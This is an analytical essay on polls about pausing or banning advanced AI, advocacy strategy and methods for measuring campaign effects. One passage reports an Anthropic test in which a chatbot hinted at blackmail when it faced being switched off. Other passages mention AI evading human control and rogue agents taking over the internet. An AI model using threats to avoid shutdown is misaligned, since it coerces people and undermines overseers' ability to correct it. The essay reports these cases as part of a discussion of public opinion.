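In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter, asked 2,000 adults more directly about stopping AI development (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). Of these, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The same share wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Only 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible.

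The Future of Life Institute released the poll alongside a call to prohibit superintelligence, and quoted its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted maximum speed. That includes about 31% who didn't insist on proof of safety first either, some of whom may have been unsure. The 64% who did insist on it is a much better estimate of how many people agreed with him, though the figure comes from a group that campaigns on the issue and explained the terms to participants before asking.

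### A ban against no rules, and a ban against safety rules

The most useful poll on this subject made people choose. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, and AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact questions. They compared three policies:

- **No regulation.** Users would be responsible for anything illegal they did with AI, and the companies that make it would face no new rules.
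- **Guardrails.** Companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including protections that stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control.
- **A ban.** For the time being, it would be illegal to build AI more powerful than today's. Companies could build it only after research had proved it safe.

The institute sometimes calls the third policy an "outright ban", but it is temporary and conditional, so it matches what most advocates mean by a pause.

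| Choice offered | Ban | Guardrails | No regulation | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | – | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | – | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | – | 13% |

Voters favoured a ban by more than three to one when the alternative was no regulation, but the same voters rejected an almost identically described ban by three to one when the alternative was guardrails. A pollster could truthfully report either result. Since 63% chose the ban over no regulation and 21% chose it over guardrails, at least two-thirds of the first group did not choose it over guardrails. The AI Policy Institute reasonably concludes that this group's first answer was more a rejection of unregulated AI than a call for prohibition.

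Its questions about data centres followed the same pattern. Support for banning data centres from the respondent's area was 57% when the alternative was a local data centre with no AI rules, and 38% when that data centre's AI systems had to meet safety standards.

When people are asked "Do you support a pause?", they have to imagine the alternative themselves. Two people who otherwise agree may answer differently, one saying yes because they imagine companies doing as they please and the other saying no because they imagine a strict regulator. Their answers are therefore a poor guide to how they would react once a rival bill existed.

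The guardrails option also had an advantage because its wording implied that guardrails would work. Voters read that companies would have to prevent AI from evading human control, and nothing in the question suggested that this might be impossible. A ban would have little purpose if it were possible, but Yudkowsky and Soares want one because they think nobody knows how to build such a guardrail for a superintelligence. A voter who chose guardrails may have rejected a ban, or may never have heard this reason for it.

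This helps to explain an apparent contradiction in the same survey, where 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That sounds a lot like the ban, but at least 48% of voters must have agreed with the statement and still preferred guardrails to a ban (82 + 66 − 100). They may have thought guardrails would provide the control. They may also have wanted companies to keep improving AI until it was close to human ability, whereas the ban would start now.

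The AI Policy Institute describes its work as research to inform lawmakers and the public, but it also has a position. Its *New Polling*, which announced surveys of battleground districts and states in January 2026, argued that voters "want lawmakers to act" and emphasised guardrails, which had won in June among options the institute wrote.

The institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". The published wording of these three doesn't support this, since none mentions a cost of guardrails, such as slower progress. When the survey did give opponents' arguments, support for oversight was lower but still well ahead of opposition, ranging from 59% for national-security testing to 71% for mandatory safety tests before release. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland got a similar result in summer 2025. Its 1,202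 participants found the argument that regulation could harm innovation fairly persuasive, yet majorities of both parties favoured five proposals to regulate AI.

So voters probably do prefer safety rules to no rules. The two-to-one or three-to-one margins are less reliable, especially because voters had probably answered several questions about AI's dangers before they chose between policies.

### How much did wording matter in 2023?

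The first polls on a pause are often cited as proof that wording can produce almost any answer. Just after the open letter appeared, YouGov (2023) told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because they feared AI's risks. It then asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% supported it. Later that month, Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral question and found 51% in favour.

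But the polls differed in more than wording, and the best evidence suggests the wording had a modest effect. In its second poll that April, YouGov randomly assigned people to three versions of the question. Support was 57% when the question mentioned no letter, 61% with the original wording, and 60% when YouGov added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks. Only about 330 people saw each version, so the margin of error on any difference is seven or eight points. Mentioning the technology leaders may have raised support a little or not at all.

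Support for the original wording fell from 69% to 61% in about a week, which is probably too large a drop to be chance. Support may have fallen because the letter was no longer fresh news, or because the second poll asked its questions in a different order.

In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) report the Rethink Priorities poll of 2,444 adults. In the question, they mentioned only "some" technology leaders, added that others disagreed, and offered a neutral option. They found that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

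The neutral option explains only part of the lower support in Elsey and Moss's poll. In that poll, 24% took no side, compared with about 20% for YouGov's balanced version. Among people who did take a side, 67% supported the pause in Elsey and Moss's poll and 75% in YouGov's. Differences in wording or participants could explain the rest of the gap.

Offering "maybe" as an answer made a bigger difference. In the same month, the Existential Risk Observatory asked 300 Americans whether AI laboratories should pause for at least six months. Only 24% said yes, and 37% said maybe. After each participant saw one news item about the risk, 39% said yes. A reader pointed out that people recruited through Prolific are more liberal and educated than Americans overall, so the percentages may differ nationally. But many of the 28% who "somewhat" supported a pause in YouGov's first poll might also have said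 "maybe" if that had been an option.

| Source | What people could choose | Share for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll, 2023 | Support or oppose a six-month pause, after reading about the letter | 69% |
| YouGov, second poll, 2023 | Support or oppose a six-month pause, with no mention of the letter | 57% |
| Elsey and Moss | Support, oppose or stay neutral, after reading both views | 51% |
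| Existential Risk Observatory | Yes, no or maybe, before seeing any news item | 24% |
| Future of Life Institute | An immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or guardrails | 21% |

Support for a pause was lowest in the polls that offered an option between a halt and no action. In 2023, Elsey and Moss worried that questions about AI could produce "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. Some of the support for a pause probably consists of such answers. But only a minority opposed the pause in every poll that asked people to support or oppose it, so the public was at least not hostile to the idea.

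### What happened when AI company leaders asked for a slowdown?

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours on 12 September 2026, four of the most powerful people in the industry endorsed slower AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that companies must pace the development of the most advanced models, and warned that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet, possibly within six months. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed later that day.

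Amodei and Altman were not asking for a pause. Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, government regulation, and coordination between companies and countries. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), Altman said that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Amodei thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed even this, arguing that each company could set its own pace.

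President Trump rejected the idea the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that he allowed for some guardrails but said "whoever wins with AI wins". He blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". Three days earlier he had dismissed fears of extinction outright.

This rejection was very different from the laughter in the White House press room three years earlier. Trump treated the warning as false and the slowdown as an advantage for China. A more dignified speaker or less dramatic wording would not address either objection.

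People who have no settled opinion on an issue often adopt the view of a leader they trust, so such statements could change poll answers without changing anyone's understanding of AI. The company leaders might make a slowdown seem either respectable or suspect. David Sacks, a former Trump official, suggested that the calls could be a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) also thought Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking public favour and trying to set their own safety rules.

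There is little sign so far that Trump has turned his voters against slowing AI down. More than half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, about two weeks after he said the opposite. Democrats were 22 points more likely to say so, but much of that gap probably existed before his statement. In June, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferred a ban to no regulation, a difference of 17 points. In 2023, by contrast, Elsey and Moss found no differences by party in views on a pause.

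His argument about China doesn't clearly settle the matter for most people either. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults thought competing with China should be a high priority in AI policy. But 71% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute put keeping AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage ahead of giving developers freedom to innovate. The China argument therefore has the same weakness in polls as the pause, because its popularity depends on the alternative offered.

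The AP-NORC and CBS News polls can't show how much the September statements mattered, because everyone was polled after the same news had come out, whether or not they had heard it. A pollster could find out by randomly dividing participants into four equal groups before asking them all about a conditional pause. The first group would be told that AI company leaders want a slowdown, the second that Trump opposes it, the third both, and the fourth neither. If Republican support fell from 55% to 35% among those told about Trump, a campaign should expect to lose much of its Republican support as soon as the issue became a partisan fight. If support hardly changed, opinion would be firmer than critics of these polls suppose.

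### If the public already agrees, why not speak plainly?

Some advocates conclude from the polls that they have nothing to fear from the public and should say exactly what they believe. Large majorities favor keeping AI under human control, which supports this view. So does the Future of Life Institute poll, in which participants who rated reasons for not developing advanced AI gave some of the highest ratings to human extinction, people becoming enfeebled, and the concentration of power. The poll supplied these reasons, so the ratings do not show that extinction was already on participants' minds, but they suggest that an advocate who mentions it won't shock them.

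The argument often rests on the assumption that people keep quiet because they don't realise how many others agree. The only direct evidence on this, a 2023 poll by Elsey and Moss, is evidence against it. The poll asked people what share of the population thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, but the true share, judging by people's own answers, was 9%. If believers were keeping quiet because they underestimated how many others agreed, the guesses should have been too low.

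Elsey and Moss point out that some people may have hidden their own belief for fear of seeming unhinged, in which case the guesses could be closer to the truth than the 9%. The question was also about a very strong belief, so people might still underestimate how many others are concerned about AI or would like it to slow down.

A bigger assumption is that politicians do what most voters want. They have more reason to care about voters whose vote depends on the issue. Suppose 60% of voters support a pause and 25% oppose it, but only 2% of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, compared with 8% of the opponents. A politician who backs the pause gains 1.2% of the electorate (0.6 × 0.02) and loses 2% (0.25 × 0.08). The politician would lose votes overall by taking the popular side, even if no company spent money on the campaign.

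AP-NORC's results suggest that neither party had much to gain from the issue in September. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23% trusted the Democrats more on it, while 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. However, Berkowitz describes legislators who, 51 days before the midterm elections, saw a political advantage in cracking down on AI and begged the Speaker to keep the House in session. Politicians may act on an issue before it influences many people's votes if they expect it to do so later. In June, 74% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute thought AI would become a more important political issue.

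Plain speaking is more promising with officials who already have some freedom to act, because the polls can reassure them that the public won't be outraged. Broad agreement isn't enough to move officials who are waiting for voters to demand something.

### Would jobs and children make AI a voting issue?

Other advocates look at the same polls and worry about how little people care. Few voters rank AI among their top issues, and in a 2023 survey by Elsey and Moss, 72% of adults said that in daily life they worried only a little or not at all about its negative effects. If politicians respond to what voters care about most, it makes sense to talk about dangers that people already feel.

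One interview about the AP-NORC poll shows why this might work. According to Fortune, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said he had no way of controlling what happened. He didn't laugh at the idea of killer robots, but he was most worried about losing his job, and could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night.

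The data-centre questions add to the worry that people angry about jobs would settle for a remedy that does nothing about extinction. Support for a ban fell by 19 points when voters could instead have a data centre with rules, which included safety and security requirements and job protections such as worker retraining. The survey doesn't show which rule reassured them, but the promise of retraining may have been enough for some.

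Advocates who choose this approach therefore need to know which solutions their audience would accept. They could ask people worried about jobs to choose between a pause and generous support for displaced workers. If most chose the support, a campaign about jobs would be a weak way to win a pause, however many people it mobilised.

A campaign about jobs makes more sense for advocates who mainly want a regulator, or who think legislators will do nothing about AI until the issue threatens their seats.

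### Can advocates argue for the policy without mentioning extinction?

Many people favour restrictions on AI without expecting it to kill everyone. In June 2026, 82% of voters wanted companies to demonstrate control before building AI smarter than humans, while only about a quarter of voters in another poll thought extinction was likely. This suggests a simpler strategy of asking for the policy and letting people support it for their own reasons.

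In Elsey and Moss's 2023 poll, the oldest people seemed to be the most supportive of a pause, although belief that AI might cause extinction declined with age. Older people's support for a pause therefore probably didn't come from fear of extinction.

The pattern may not have lasted. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. But in AP-NORC's September poll, people under 30 were more worried than people over 60 about how fast AI was developing. The questions differed, so it isn't clear whether young people's views changed.

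Belief in the danger is still linked to support for a pause. Elsey and Moss found that people were more likely to support one if they thought extinction within 50 years was more likely, or if they expected AI to do more harm in general. People who expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose it. These are correlations, and someone who dislikes AI for other reasons may be more likely both to believe the warning and to back a pause.

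A person's reason for supporting a policy determines which substitutes they will accept. Someone who wants a pause because AI makes cyberattacks easier can settle for mandatory security tests, and someone who fears deepfakes can settle for labels on AI-generated content. Only a person who thinks a superintelligence would escape any available control has a strong reason to refuse both. If advocates leave out that reason, supporters may abandon the pause once they are offered guardrails instead, as most did in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

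A supporter who has heard only that AI is moving too fast has little to say to the argument that a pause would let China win, because falling behind could easily seem worse than moving fast. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the race has no winner because whoever builds a superintelligence first will die with everyone else, but advocates can't make that reply without the extinction premise.

For a pause, arguing for the policy alone therefore probably wins support that is wide but easy to lose.

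### Is a pause the wrong request?

Perhaps advocates should ask for something other than a pause, since respondents preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21% and CBS News found that people want to slow AI down without stopping it. Elsey and Moss had already concluded in 2023 that more extreme positions might have "little mass appeal", partly because more people expected AI to do good overall than harm.

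Some people who fear superintelligence have already changed their request. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July essay by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The essay's six writers doubt that people can prevent superintelligence and propose delaying it until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. This sounds closer to what most Americans say they want, though the polls above didn't include it as an option. The 14-year delay is also far longer than the six months in the open letter.

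Winning support for a global halt is harder than for a national one because a global halt needs a treaty. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% of voters supported working with other countries on shared safety standards, after reading that China might carry on without restrictions. Republicans supported it by 49% to 33%. But when Fox News asked registered voters in May to choose between coordinating with other countries on AI and acting independently, six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently, while six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate. Some conservatives in the dial tests supported a binding agreement, so a detailed proposal might win more support than the general idea. Still, advocates should not count on Republican support for a treaty.

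The polls don't rule out asking for a pause, because a policy can become law without being the public's favourite. Legislators often have to choose between one bill and doing nothing, and given that choice, poll respondents preferred the temporary ban by 63% to 17%. The chances of a pause therefore depend on who controls the alternatives. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause in September. If AI companies and their allies had offered no plan of their own, his could have been the only serious response to the summer's incidents.

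The company leaders' calls for a slowdown may have changed that. They lent authority to the warning, but they also offered the public a middle option with evaluators and careful pacing. Berkowitz suggests offering it may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. People who would have chosen a pause over nothing can now choose pacing, even if they fully believe Amodei's warning. Support for a pause could therefore fall even if advocates convince the public of the danger.

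A demand for a pause could also make guardrails look moderate and help them pass. Advocates who think guardrails would be enough should welcome that, but those who think they would fail have to persuade people that nobody can yet build the controls that the guardrails option promises. Some insiders agree. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief scientist said in September that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what its makers intend, well enough to keep going at full speed.

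An experiment could test whether more voters would support a temporary ban if they knew that AI companies do not yet know how to guarantee control over systems smarter than humans. Half of the voters would read this fact before choosing between guardrails and a ban, and the other half would read only the original question. If support for the ban rose from 21% to 40% among those who read it, beliefs about guardrails would mostly explain the low support, and advocates would have good reason to keep asking for a pause and explain why rules alone won't work. If support stayed near 21%, most voters would apparently dislike a ban even when they doubted the alternative, and advocates would do better to ask for a slower, conditional path.

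## How can a campaign tell whether its strategy is working?

To find out whether its strategy works, a campaign has to compare people who had the chance to see its message with similar people who didn't. Few AI campaigns seem to have done this. Campaigns usually publish view counts, and supporters and critics guess the message's effect from what people post online.

### Why do visible reactions mislead?

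Most people who see a message never respond to it in public. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote in a thread on X that neither company was acting responsibly. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) puts the thread's views at 173 million and describes a fierce reaction against people who warn about AI. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts for his analysis. Even if each had come from a different viewer of the thread, that would be about one post for every 17,300 views.

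People who post a lot are also unusual. Pew Research Center found in 2019 that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of the posts by American adults there.

Suppose 10,000 people watch a video about AI extinction. It makes 2,000 of them more worried, and 1% of those say so in the comments. Another 200 find it ridiculous, and a quarter of those say so. The comments then contain 50 jeers and 20 expressions of worry, although the video worried ten times as many people as it amused.

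Friendly reactions can mislead too. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, describes telling strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." They usually want to hear more. But few people would openly laugh at a stranger who had just said that, and those who found him odd may have ended the conversation early.

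Some reactions are paid for or fake. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers on X probably took money to promote mostly pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of their posts did not disclose this, but one disclosed advertisement did name Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a political group funded by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Build American AI admitted in June that a contractor had been running anonymous X accounts. Obsolete describes two accounts linked to the group that appeared to be on opposite sides of the AI debate.

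Johnston, who works for an industry watchdog, concludes that people tied to the AI industry and the White House produced or amplified much of September's backlash. He found the accounts by searching for particular attacks, so his analysis can't show what share of all critics had such ties. He also found prominent critics with no known connection to the industry. Still, a wave of mockery may partly reflect how hard a campaign's opponents are working.

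Attention can also rise much faster than belief. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling that suggests AI's salience rose more in one week that September than in the previous year. Yet Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of 1,277 adults polled from 17 to 20 September thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. If the August poll was about the same size, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. Fear of extinction may have grown more, since the question didn't ask about it.

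### Which outcomes should a campaign measure?

A message has to pass through several stages before it changes a law, and it can fail at any of them.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Evidence from AI campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many people in the target audience watched, and for how long | Plenty, but mostly total views |
| Comprehension | Whether people can explain the claim and the request in their own words | Very little outside experiments |
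| Belief | Risk estimates, compared with those of people who did not get the message | Experiments with short texts, and one talk without a comparison group |
| Salience | Which problems people name without a prompt | Polls taken after news events |
| Action | Calls to representatives, signatures, donations, attendance | One petition trial and some protest counts |
| Policy | Votes, sponsors and changes to the text of bills | Politicians' endorsements |

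Paying established video creators increases reach. ControlAI told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* drew 1.8 million.

But people can watch a warning without believing it. *SciShow* presenter Hank Green said he took a range of views on AI seriously but leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Some of his viewers presumably came away thinking the same.

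The Philadelphia Inquirer also describes an initial flop by Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety. The video covered an Anthropic test in which a chatbot hinted at blackmail when it faced being switched off. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. The new title probably won more clicks, but to find out what viewers understood, someone would have to ask them whether the chatbot had threatened a real person or a fictional one in a test.

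The published cost figures also measure only reach. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a pitch for a training programme, estimates that a dollar spent on such videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing. Some advocates adjust viewing time for the quality of the audience and the accuracy of the message, but they score both using their own judgement.

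At Mox's rate, $100,000 buys 12 million minutes, or 1.2 million ten-minute viewings. If 1% of viewers come to believe the warning and 1% of those phone a representative, the campaign gets 120 calls at $833 each. A series of careful interviews might get only a quarter as many viewings for the same money, but if 2% of viewers come to believe the warning and 5% of those phone, it gets 300 calls at $333 each. A campaign that compared only viewing time would therefore choose the series that produced fewer calls.

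The link from belief to action looks especially weak. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. A few months later, PauseAI's largest protest drew about 300 people. The best evidence on action is the British trial in which more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition, but extinction came last among the harms tested.

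Counting protesters does not show whether a protest changed anyone else's mind, so advocates have to rely on evidence from other movements. Social Change Lab's research finds that protest movements have shifted public opinion by between a few points and a little over ten, with weaker and more disputed effects on policy. Political scientists also disagree about how much public opinion affects policy. Gilens and Page concluded in 2014 that economic elites dominate American policy, whereas a review by Burstein found that public opinion does influence it, particularly on salient issues. ControlAI lists more than a hundred British parliamentarians as supporters, but it gained their support by lobbying them directly rather than through public opinion, and they have yet to pass the measures.

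Campaign spending can appear to backfire. Leading the Future, which launched with $100 million, attacked Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-sponsored a bill to regulate AI and was running for Congress. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) reports that he gained support after the attacks began. He might have gained it without them, so what happens after a campaign isn't enough to show what effect the campaign had.

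### How can a campaign estimate what would have happened anyway?

The most reliable method is to choose at random who gets the message. A campaign could list 80 towns, pick 40 at random and buy online advertisements only in those. A pollster would then question people in all 80 towns without mentioning the campaign. The comparison has to include everyone surveyed in the advertising towns, because people who remember an advertisement about AI were probably more interested in AI to begin with. Including everyone makes the measured effect smaller. If one resident in five sees the advertisement and concern among those people rises by ten percentage points, concern across the whole town rises by only two.

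Supporters may dislike leaving half the towns out. The campaign can instead reach every region eventually, in an order drawn by lot, and compare the regions it has reached with those still waiting. This comparison is possible only until the last region gets the message, so the wait has to be long enough for the effect to show.

A campaign that has already chosen its areas can compare them with others that have similar politics, ages, education and past levels of concern about AI. This is weaker evidence than assigning areas at random, because the areas may differ in ways nobody measured. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), published on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that the Future of Life Institute put $8 million into advertisements for AI regulation in key states. Politically important states also attract more advertising from other groups, so a less important state would be a poor match.

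Online videos can reach people in the comparison areas, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. To evaluate a video released nationwide, the campaign would need the platform to withhold it from a random group of users.

Here is an invented example, in which a pollster measures the share of adults concerned that AI could cause extinction:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
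| Campaign areas | 24% | 33% | +9 points |
| Other areas | 24% | 31% | +7 points |

Suppose concern rises from 24% to 33% in the campaign's areas and from 24% to 31% in areas where it did nothing. The campaign's estimated effect is (33 − 24) − (31 − 24) = 2 points. If the campaign cost $500,000 and its areas contain a million adults, it made about 20,000 people concerned, at $25 each. If it had polled only its own areas and credited itself with the whole nine-point rise, it would have counted 90,000 people at less than $6 each.

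This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that concern in the campaign areas would also have risen by seven points without the campaign. Earlier polls can help check this. If concern was already rising faster in the campaign areas, some or all of the two points may not be due to the campaign.

The two-point estimate is also imprecise. If each of the four percentages came from a separate poll of 1,000 people, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from −3.5 to +7.5 points. The campaign would need about 15,700 people in each poll, or 63,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect.

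Interviewing the same people before and after the campaign requires a much smaller sample, because each person's usual attitude cancels out. If answers before and after had a correlation of 0.7, about 4,750 people in each group would be enough. Participants should also come from many areas, because with only one area per group, a local row over a data centre could produce the whole difference.

### Did campaigns cause the rise in concern in 2026?

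In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI with more than $1 billion from a few wealthy donors (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

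That comparison has the same flaw as polling only the areas where a campaign runs. China and the United States differ in their economies and news media, among other things, and a single poll cannot show whether American opinion changed when donors started spending. Sacks would need to show that American opinion turned against AI faster than opinion in similar countries where donors spent little.

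Open Philanthropy, the largest of the funders he criticised, replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also sees enormous potential in the technology. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, argued that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers those donors talk about. His argument is a good reply about dislike of AI in general but a weaker one about extinction, since half the respondents to a YouGov poll had just said that AI was likely to destroy humanity.

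Sacks has also blamed AI companies' own chief executives, saying in March 2026 that they were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). Both explanations could be partly right, but a national poll can't separate them.

By September there were several more possible explanations. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that years of earlier warnings had little effect, and that the Hugging Face incident and AI breakthroughs in mathematics made people more receptive before Coxon's resignation spread the fear widely. If he is right, the same message would have had much less effect a year earlier, and a campaign should not expect an old test result to hold after a major incident.

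Unease about AI had been growing for much longer. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported in May that negative views of AI had risen from 34% to just over 50% in three years, and linked the backlash to jobs, electricity bills, inequality and the environment. YouGov found that fear of extinction has risen since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives. Anyone who credits a national campaign with that rise has to explain why it affected liberals but not conservatives.

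Some critics think the resignation was part of a campaign. Hallas (2026) reports Sacks's suggestion that it was "orchestrated" in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues this at greater length in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He believes Coxon's fear is sincere, but argues that Coxon belonged to an organised movement before joining either company and that the movement helped with publicity. Coxon wrote that the resignation was "not a marketing stunt".

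Even if the critics are right, the resignation's effect is hard to measure because the whole country heard about it at once. A pollster who interviewed people every day could compare answers from just before and just after 8 September, but only for a few days, because the heads of the AI companies called for a slowdown on 12 September. Campaigns may well have contributed to the year's rise in concern, but nobody has published a comparison that shows by how much.

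### Could the warnings do harm?

In April 2026, a 20-year-old Texas man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's San Francisco home. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’…* (Angelo, 2026) reports that authorities found a manifesto warning that AI would cause human extinction and threatening murder. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Substack account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

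Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the industry figures who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". He told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences".

Advocates should take seriously the charge that their warnings can encourage violence, because someone who believes that a few identifiable people are about to kill everyone may think violence is justified. But an attacker's manifesto shows what he believed, not whether he would have attacked someone anyway or whether milder wording would have stopped him. AI executives have also spent years telling the public that their products might cause human extinction (Fortune, 2026). Other complaints about AI have preceded violence too. Someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indiana councilman who supported a data centre,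 and left a sign reading "no data centers".

A campaign can't use polls to measure the rare danger that a message will lead someone to violence. If a message reached 3,000 people and none of them became violent, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 1,000 people in an audience of a million (statisticians divide three by the sample size to get this limit). But a campaign can test whether a message makes people more likely to say that violence against AI companies is justified, since that view is more common than violence itself. It can also condemn violence and give frightened people something lawful to do.

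Online applause for the attack is poor evidence of what the public felt. Angelo quotes comments such as "Finally some good news on my feed" and infers a widespread fear of AI, "at least across the internet". Some calls for violence may also be insincere. Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* alleges that Leading the Future funded fake accounts that posed as its opponents and posted such calls. The group campaigns against the industry, and Build American AI's admission about its contractor does not prove the allegation.

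Political backlash is easier to measure. Johnston found that posts calling effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding for AI safety, a "doomer cult" spiked after Coxon's resignation, as did posts connecting AI safety to the "woke left". The White House joined in. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money from both camps had polarised the field, so that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it. A campaign should therefore report its effect on Republicans and Democrats separately. A message that gains five points among Democrats and loses five among Republicans could look harmless on average but still cause the defeat of a bill that needs support from both parties.

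Critics also accuse advocates of helping Anthropic or other large AI companies, which might benefit from strict rules. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that independent experts are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, also rejects the charge, but he thinks many people in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies". Such ties could reduce trust in a campaign, so the campaign should ask people who they think it works for.

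Some of a strategy's harms would appear only years later. In 2023, some advocates worried that the warnings had succeeded too early, and that politicians who had repeated them would look foolish if nothing terrible had happened by 2028. Others answered that AI would keep improving and the worry would keep looking reasonable. Events have favoured the second group so far, but people will probably remember any date a campaign gives for catastrophe.

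### What should a campaign decide in advance?

People who have spent months on a campaign will want to believe it worked, so they should write down what would count as success before they start, and give a copy to someone outside the campaign. A rule for a campaign in favour of an AI bill might look like this:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Target audience | Voters in 80 districts whose representatives are undecided, with advertisements in a random 40 |
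| Outcome | The share who name AI, unprompted, among the three issues most likely to decide their vote |
| Smallest effect worth having | 2 points, eight weeks after the advertisements start |
| Acceptable backlash | At most 1 point more people calling the warning absurd, no loss of support for the bill in either party, and no rise in approval of violence |
| Result that changes the campaign's course | A 95% confidence interval entirely below 2 points, or backlash beyond the limit |

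The smallest worthwhile effect depends on what else the money could fund. If the campaign costs $500,000 per million voters and another method would make AI a priority for voters at $25 each, the campaign has to make AI a priority for at least 20,000 voters per million, or two percentage points, to be as cost-effective.

If the estimated effect is 0.5 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 1.8, the campaign should change course, because even the top of the interval is too small. If the estimate is three points, with an interval from one to five, the campaign can expand, provided the backlash stays within its limit. An interval from −3.5 to 7.5, as in the regional example, would be inconclusive. The rule could allow one larger test in that case and treat a second unclear result as a failure, since otherwise the campaign could keep testing until it got a good result by chance.

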